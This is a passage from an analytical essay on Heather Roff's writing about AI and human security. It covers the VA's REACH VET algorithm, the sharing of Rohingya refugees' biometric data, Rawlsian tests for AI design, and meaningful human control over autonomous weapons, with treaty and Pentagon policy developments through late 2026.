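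REACH VET, the suicide prevention algorithm used by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, is a good case for that question. According to Nextgov's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025), it scans health records to identify the 0.1 per cent of veterans at highest risk, and staff at each medical centre receive a list of names. People had to choose which facts about a veteran the tool would use. The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm to Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024) reported criticism that it favoured white men. The tool also took no account of whether veterans were LGBTQ+, although the department's own researchers had found that transgender veterans die by suicide at twice the rate of others. The department released a second version in 2025 that adds military sexual trauma and violence by a partner. A social scientist who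 knew nothing about AI could have proposed both variables when the tool first came out in 2017.

REACH VET flags people so that they can get help, whereas a flag from COMPAS can lead to detention. REACH VET therefore harms the people it fails to flag, and an auditor who checked only for false positives would overlook them.

### Refugee biometrics and the Rohingya

Roff's other case is requiring fingerprints or iris scans from people who receive humanitarian aid. Agencies do this to stop fraud, such as one family collecting two rations. Roff warned that the data could also be used for political oppression, and said that policy guidance was lacking. In a footnote, she cited a refugee from Myanmar who encountered a fingerprint scanner in Malaysia and did not know what it was for, but said, "I do what UNHCR wants me to do."

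In June 2018, the month the chapter appeared, the UN refugee agency UNHCR and the government of Bangladesh began jointly registering Rohingya refugees, most of whom had fled the Myanmar army. The agency and the government collected fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and details of each family's origins. In return, the refugees got a "Smart Card", which they needed to get food and health care.

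Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reports that between 2018 and 2021 Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide whom to take back. UNHCR said it had no part in drawing up the lists, but confirmed that those from 2019 onwards used data from the joint registration. Myanmar reportedly agreed to the return of about 42,000 people.

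The organisation interviewed 24 refugees. All but one said that staff told them to register for the card and didn't mention sharing data with Myanmar. The other was asked for his consent but thought he would lose the card if he refused. Three interviewees could read the receipt, which was only in English, and one of them found a box on his already marked "yes" to sharing. Twenty-one later learned that they were on lists of people Myanmar had cleared for return, and all 21 hid in other camps. Bangladesh had not forced any of the refugees in the camps to go back.

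UNHCR's *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) gives a different account. The agency said that staff asked separately for consent to share data with Myanmar, confirmed each family's answer at least twice, and explained that anyone who refused would get the same aid. It also argued that the records helped establish the refugees' right to return, which matters to people Myanmar does not recognise as citizens.

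Twenty-four interviews can't show how many of some 880,000 refugees misunderstood what they were agreeing to, but part of the criticism rests on other evidence. UNHCR staff told Human Rights Watch that they had not discussed specific risks with refugees before registering them, and had not carried out a full data protection impact assessment, which the agency's policy requires. A UNHCR official also said on a Rohingya radio programme in 2018 that the card had no connection with repatriation.

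Roff was right about the danger but only partly right about its cause. UNHCR had adopted a data protection policy in 2015, before her first draft, but the refugees had no one who could make the agency follow it. UN agencies have immunity from national courts, and Roff's call for "regulation and accountability measures" doesn't mention this obstacle. The case also involved very little AI, since a database and an agreement to share it were enough to create the danger.

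### Registration in 2025 and 2026

The rules on refusal became harsher. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) reported that 300 to 400 families had lost food aid and other services after refusing to give biometric data. Many had lived in the camps since the early 1990s. One of them, Afzol Mia, said in The Diplomat's *No Fingerprint, No Food* (2025), "They said it was optional, then they took away our food."

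Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugees off food aid list* reports UNHCR's defence. The agency said that funds were shrinking, that it had to prevent aid from being diverted, and that the families could still register at any time. It also said that health facilities remained open to them, which the families denied. UNHCR added that it does not share Rohingya biometrics with Myanmar. That may be true, but in the earlier case Bangladesh passed on the data.

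According to UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Bangladesh* (2026), the government's decision to enrol newly arrived refugees biometrically allowed them to get cards for food, cooking gas and other supplies. ReliefWeb reported that the enrolment had identified 136,518 people by the end of October. The cards did not give them individual refugee documents.

Bangladesh has also sought to use the data for a new purpose, to stop Rohingya from obtaining Bangladeshi identity cards and passports. In March 2025 Rohingya Khobor's *Rohingya Reject UNHCR-Bangladesh Biometric Data Agreement, Fear Persecution* (2025) reported opposition in the camps to an agreement that would let the authorities check refugee records against the national identity system. In August the Election Commission was still waiting for UNHCR to give it access to the database, according to *EC still unable to access 'Rohingya database'*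 (2025).

UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* for refugees in Bangladesh sets out a new arrangement for 2026, in which UNHCR continues to store the data but seven government bodies get access through a new database. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* lists the seven, which include the home ministry, the Election Commission, the passport department and the telecoms regulator, and mentions legal SIM cards as an early benefit for refugees. Prothom Alo's *Bangladeshi Mizanur faces passport complications after registering at refugee camp for relief* reports that the government has now linked the refugee database to the national identity server, which compares fingerprints automatically. The system also identifies Bangladeshis who once registered as refugees to get relief, and the authorities have received about 1,000 applications to remove names.

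People gave these fingerprints to get food, and the prints now affect who can hold a passport, though a state may reasonably check who is on its voter list. In August 2026, CNA's *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026) reported a figure about seven times the 2021 figure of 42,000. The number alone doesn't show which records Myanmar used.

### Rawls's test and Sen's objection

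Roff suggests testing AI applications against "something like" the difference principle, John Rawls's rule that inequalities are justified only if they most benefit the least advantaged. An agency would compare the possible designs, identify who is worst off under each, and choose the one whose worst-off group fares best.

Suppose a camp has 1,000 families and 1,000 rations, and fraud takes 100 of the rations. Without biometrics, each family gets nine-tenths of a ration. With compulsory biometrics, the fraud stops and 980 families get a full ration, but 20 families refuse to register and get nothing. The compulsory scheme fails the test because its worst-off families have no food. Scanning those who agree and checking the others another way, perhaps by home visits, does better, provided the fraud doesn't return. Sending the data to Myanmar without real consent also fails, because it adds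 a danger and no food.

The test doesn't clearly settle whether to build the database. Registration means more food now and a small risk that some government will misuse the records in ten years. The hungriest family and the family with most to fear from Myanmar may not be the same one, and nobody can use the principle to identify the least advantaged without first deciding how to weigh hunger against persecution. Rawls put basic liberties ahead of material gains, which might settle some of these cases, but Roff borrows only the difference principle. Rawls also devised that principle for the main institutions of a society rather than for single programmes.

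In a footnote Roff mentions an objection from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?* that the principle pays too little attention to people's differing needs and capabilities. Two refugees may hold the same card as everyone else in the camp, but one has fingertips too worn from manual work for the scanner to read, and the other can't walk to the distribution point. They are equal to the others if judged by what they hold, but Sen would ask whether they can actually eat.

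This is a better way to find the people a registration scheme fails, and it fits the idea of human security. But it doesn't make hunger and persecution easier to compare. Roff reports Sen's objection without changing her test to address it.

### Open source and shared data

Roff wants AI for human security to be open source because human security is not "for an elite few". She also calls it imperative both to share data more widely and to protect them "to the greatest possible extent", but no one can fully share and fully protect the same data. Relief agencies can safely publish most road maps and flood forecasts, but not a list of fingerprints and home villages. The Rohingya case shows the danger of one government passing such a list to another. Roff gives no rule for telling the two kinds of data apart or for deciding who may refuse a request, though she needed both.

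ProPublica found the bias in COMPAS from the scores and criminal records of thousands of named people, and didn't need the code. It could get this data because Florida has strong open-records laws. Strict data protection might have prevented the investigation, while open code without the records would have revealed much less.

Roff also co-wrote a report that took a more cautious view of openness. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, came out in February 2018, four months before the Chatham House chapter. It proposed that researchers in especially risky areas assess the dangers before publishing, and that developers consider giving access to some systems through a central service instead of releasing them. Roff was one of 26 authors, so the report doesn't show what she thought of each proposal. Her chapter makes no exception for software that is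 dangerous in the wrong hands, probably because she had written it by 2017.

The dispute in 2026 is mostly about open weights, meaning trained model parameters that anyone can download. These provide part of what Roff wanted, because a small charity can run a capable model cheaply on its own computers without sending refugees' details to a technology company. But she also wanted people to know what data a model had learned from and what its developers had assumed, which they can't learn from the parameters alone. OpenAI, which she cited as an attempt to make AI open to all, now keeps its strongest models closed.

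Attackers can download the same models, and the developer can't cut them off afterwards. Keeping the weights private would not stop every attacker, since some could still buy or steal access. A small relief organisation with a database of refugees and no security staff would struggle to defend itself against either kind of attacker.

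## Autonomous weapons and military AI in Roff's other work

The Chatham House chapter hardly mentions weapons, but Roff is better known for her work on military AI. She had already spent several years on autonomous weapons when she wrote the chapter, and soon afterwards she helped to draft ethics principles for the US military. She came to the subject from humanitarian intervention, the use of force to protect people in another country, which is closely related to human security.

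### Why not send robots?

Roff's book, *Global Justice, Kant and the Responsibility to Protect* (2013), grew out of her doctoral thesis. The responsibility to protect is the doctrine that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities such as genocide. A common objection is that no government should send its soldiers to die in somebody else's war. In a June 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, Roff recalled reading *Wired for War*, Peter Singer's book on military robots, and wondering why governments couldn't send robots instead.

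She soon decided this was a terrible argument, because sending machines would signal to the people under attack that they were "not really worth human lives".

Her answer is persuasive when a government could send soldiers but chooses machines to avoid the risk, and weaker when the alternative is to send nobody. People facing a massacre would probably accept robots, whatever message came with them, and Roff herself complains in the chapter that governments neglect places where they have no strategic interest. But someone would still have to decide whom the robots could shoot and who would answer for a mistake, problems that Roff worked on for years.

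Roff has worked on autonomous weapons and military AI both in universities and close to the military. Her curriculum vitae lists a term teaching at the US Air Force Academy in 2011, posts at Oxford and Arizona State University from 2015 to 2017, and a move in 2018 from DeepMind to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the US government. By 2024 she was at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation specialising in military affairs.

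### Meaningful human control

*Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016) explains that the British disarmament group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Richard Moyes, who runs the group, began using the phrase in 2013 and left its meaning vague. Roff joined him in 2014 to define it more clearly, and later wrote that Moyes privately called it a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate.

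Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, gave diplomats at UN talks in Geneva a fuller account. They start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all. And a person who presses "fire" because a computer says so, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any real sense. From these they derive four elements of control:

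- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that it works within known limits, fails safely and lets its operators find out why it acted as it did.
- The user has accurate information about the goal, the weapon and the place where it will operate.
- A person starts the attack while that information is still current, and a person, or at least another system or process, can step in.
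- Identifiable people answer for the result, as do the organisations that produced the weapon.

Each element needs support before, during and after a war. Engineers design and test the weapon beforehand, and the armed forces train people to use it. During the fighting, a commander judges each attack. Afterwards, courts and superiors hold people responsible for what went wrong.

In an October 2019 interview with the Carnegie Council, Roff gave a simple example of an autonomous weapon. A commander has good intelligence that there are tanks in an area, marks the area's boundaries by latitude and longitude, and sends the weapon to attack the tanks inside.

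Suppose that the weapon recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 5 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. In an area of desert with ten tanks and four lorries, it will hit nine or ten tanks and will usually spare all the lorries. If the area also includes a town with 200 civilian vehicles, it will hit about ten of those too. The weapon is equally reliable in both cases, so a commander who knows only the test results can't tell a lawful attack from a disaster. The commander also needs to know what is in the area, and that information goes out of date. If refugees start driving through the desert an hour after the commander marks the area, someone has to be able to stop the attack.

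Suppose the weapon finishes attacking the first group of tanks and then detects another 50 km away. Under the briefing, it can't attack them on its own, because a human has to order each new attack and judge whether it is lawful. A general's approval of the whole campaign isn't enough, since Roff and Moyes place the duty at the tactical level, with those who decide on the particular attack.

Roff and Moyes concede that nobody has settled how large an "attack" can be or how long it can last. A government could call a week of hunting tanks across a province a single attack, and so satisfy the wording with one decision. They saw this danger and wanted the requirement of human control to stop states from stretching the term. But their briefing gives no limit in kilometres or hours, so it works better as a set of questions for a commander than as a rule a court could apply.

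They report Roff's suggestion that advanced autonomous weapons resemble the marine mammals that navies train to find mines. If the animal does harm, its handlers may be guilty of neglecting its training or care. The comparison usefully answers the worry that nobody would be responsible, but neglect seems a minor charge if the weapon has destroyed ten family cars.

### The American standard

The Pentagon's 2012 policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not specify what counts as appropriate, as the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* points out.

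Roff compared meaningful human control with the American standard in a paper for the UN talks in December 2016, and concluded that they were nearly the same. She recounts the argument in *Magnifying human confusion*, a 2024 essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania. The US military's law of war manual places legal duties on people, since a weapon can't have any. A commander therefore has to make sure that an attack distinguishes soldiers from civilians and doesn't cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military value. American doctrine also requires both "positive" control, which ensures that forces carry out authorised orders, and "negative" control, which prevents unauthorised use. In the 2024 interview she said the main difference was that the American standard covers engineering and use, while meaningful human control also includes what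 happens after the war.

The same paper seems stricter in a summary published at the time, Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016). According to the summary, Roff argued that the need for human judgment seriously limits the use of autonomous weapons, and rules out weapons that can learn, because commanders couldn't know what those weapons would do. The two accounts are compatible, since both standards might impose the same severe limits. But a diplomat who heard only that the standards matched could think the US had nothing to change.

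Her view of learning systems later became more specific. In 2019 she objected to weapons that keep learning in the field, but thought engineers could solve this problem by training a system, freezing it and testing the frozen version. She also opposed any role for AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

### A survey of existing weapons

The Future of Life Institute's grant also paid for a dataset, which Roff put online in September 2016. She describes it as the first on autonomy in weapons, covering all publicly known systems that the five largest arms-exporting countries had fielded. It scores them on indices of self-mobility, self-direction and self-determination.

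Separate scores describe autonomy better than a yes-or-no label, because a missile that steers itself to a target chosen by its crew has some autonomy, but not the kind that worries most campaigners. The survey's weakness is that it depends on public information. Roff and Moyes acknowledged in their briefing that much of what autonomous weapons can do is classified or speculative.

The project had an audience beyond universities. Slides by Roff (2017) list testimony to the Red Cross and the UN, and a talk at a British defence ministry forum on weapons reviews.

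### Five principles for the Pentagon

In 2018 Roff became an expert adviser to the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advised the Pentagon on technology. She says she was the primary author of its AI ethics principles, though hundreds of people took part. The board published them in October 2019, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted a version in February 2020.

| Principle | What it requires |
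|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and remain responsible for AI systems and their results |
| Equitable | The department avoids unintended bias that could harm people |
| Traceable | Its experts understand the systems and can audit their data, methods and design |
| Reliable | Each system has a defined use, and engineers test its safety and security throughout its life |
| Governable | A system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and people or software can shut it down |

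The list overlaps considerably with the chapter, which calls for AI that is equitable, transparent and accountable, but these terms require less in a military setting. In the chapter, equity includes a test of how a system affects the worst-off people. For the Pentagon it means avoiding *unintended* bias, since an army intends to treat the enemy differently. For transparency, the chapter calls for open source, while the Pentagon's principle of traceability lets the department's own experts inspect a system. None of the five principles would let a family find out why a weapon mistook their car for a tank.

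The last principle is closest to the 2016 briefing. Both allow software, and not only a person, to stop a system that goes wrong.

### The human in the loop

In the 2024 interview, Roff said that she had never required a "human in the loop", someone who approves each shot, for meaningful human control, as many people do, and that she hated the phrase. She would rather ask what the operator needs to decide well, such as how many alerts a person can handle. In her essay, she adds that no soldier has physical control of an arrow or a bomb after releasing it. She sees control as the rules and procedures that people set up around a weapon.

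The 2016 briefing supports her on the narrow point. The tank weapon can fire several times without fresh approval, and a bored operator who approves every shot would fail the test. But the briefing is more demanding than her later description of it. It requires a human legal judgment for every attack, so even a military with excellent procedures would breach this if its weapons moved from one attack to the next by themselves.

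### Does the world need a treaty?

Roff also doubts that a treaty banning autonomous weapons would work. Her main example is from 1944, when the Allies used radar, a computer and shells with proximity fuses to shoot down German V-1 flying bombs. People switched on the equipment and loaded the guns, but the rest was automatic. A ban on machines that select and engage targets would therefore outlaw missile defence, and she thinks no state would sign it. She expects any signatories to a new treaty to be mostly states without the weapons, as with the treaty banning nuclear arms. She prefers confidence-building measures, in which like-minded states exchange information and agree on how they will behave.

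Human Rights Watch (2016) argued for banning fully autonomous weapons before they spread. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), which the group wrote with IHRC, a Harvard law clinic, makes the moral argument that humans should hold the power to decide on killing because they have reason and can apply broad principles to particular situations. Better sensors wouldn't resolve this objection, though they might resolve the complaint that machines can't tell a tank from a bus. Roff accepts that a moral case is possible. Its most likely legal basis is the Martens Clause, an old provision that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience", but she doubts that states would accept a ban on that ground.

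She also asks why existing law isn't enough, given that states already have to review new weapons. One answer, from the group Article 36, is that without a positive duty of human control, new technology could erode the legal framework itself. Roff and Moyes had made much the same point in 2016, writing that asserting a need for legal compliance was not enough if states could reinterpret the key terms.

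Her example from 1944 is a strong argument against banning a type of technology, but a much weaker one against a duty of control. The guns fired at one kind of target over a known area, and their crews could stop them. The guns would probably pass the four tests in her briefing. A treaty that required control over each attack could allow most missile defence and still forbid a weapon that searches a city for days for people to attack.

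Her doubt about enforcement is harder to dismiss, because the evidence from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is mixed. The trade in those mines almost stopped even though the United States, Russia and China never joined, so a treaty without the great powers can change behaviour. But in 2025, several European states bordering Russia decided to leave the treaty because they felt threatened.

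### Geneva and Washington in late 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding agreement midway through the review conference in November 2026 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations.

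The conference ended on 21 November with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three both phrases had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the final wording supports the main point.

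Roff was therefore right about the military powers and wrong to suggest that no state would sign. Her preferred alternative has lost support too. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a blueprint for responsible military AI in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, only 35 of 85 participants signed the declaration, according to Hiebert in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel declined. These voluntary declarations ask for far less than a treaty, so the main obstacle must be that the strongest military powers want fewer limits, not that autonomy is hard to define.

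American policy is moving the same way. Early in 2026 the Pentagon began requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which is a weak limit if the law doesn't specify how much human judgment is required. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon then took action against the AI company Anthropic for refusing to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

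On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports a deadline of 90 days, which fell in early September, and a review every year after that. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. They must review a weapon again if the military later changes its software, targets or surroundings enough to take it outside the original approval. A Senate defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law but doesn't spell out what human judgment involves, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

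### Who will repair the robots?

By 2024 Roff was at least as concerned with testing and repair as with law. The Pentagon was planning to build thousands of cheap autonomous systems, and she asked who would maintain them. Salt, sand and rust damage sensors, and a system trained in California may fail in a jungle because the surroundings are so different from those in its training. A special forces soldier can learn to operate a robot, but repairing one and testing it afterward take different skills, and the military already had too few people who could test such systems.

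The Pentagon has begun to deal with part of this. It is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it aims to bring into initial operation in October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November 2026 set a deadline of 4 December for directing the armed services on career fields for robotics. Career fields could produce the maintainers Roff asked for, though training them will take years.

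This is very different from the chapter's confidence about automating the supply of UN peacekeepers. Roff still saw promise in planning software, and in 2019 she named humanitarian logistics among the most hopeful uses of AI. But she came to give more weight to organisations. In the 2024 interview she said that even the best robot will disappoint if the people around it lack the training, incentives or culture to use it well. She also wrote about this subject in her newsletter, with a post on maintenance in May 2024 and one on human-machine teaming that November. A year later, the November post was still her latest there.

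Roff remained interested in data, but that interest also made her more cautious. She praised the forecasting system EMBERS in the chapter, but in 2019 she was reluctant to let software recommend a course of action in a war. She reasoned that armed conflict changes fast and is sometimes rare, so planners may have plenty of data about other situations and very little about the one they face.
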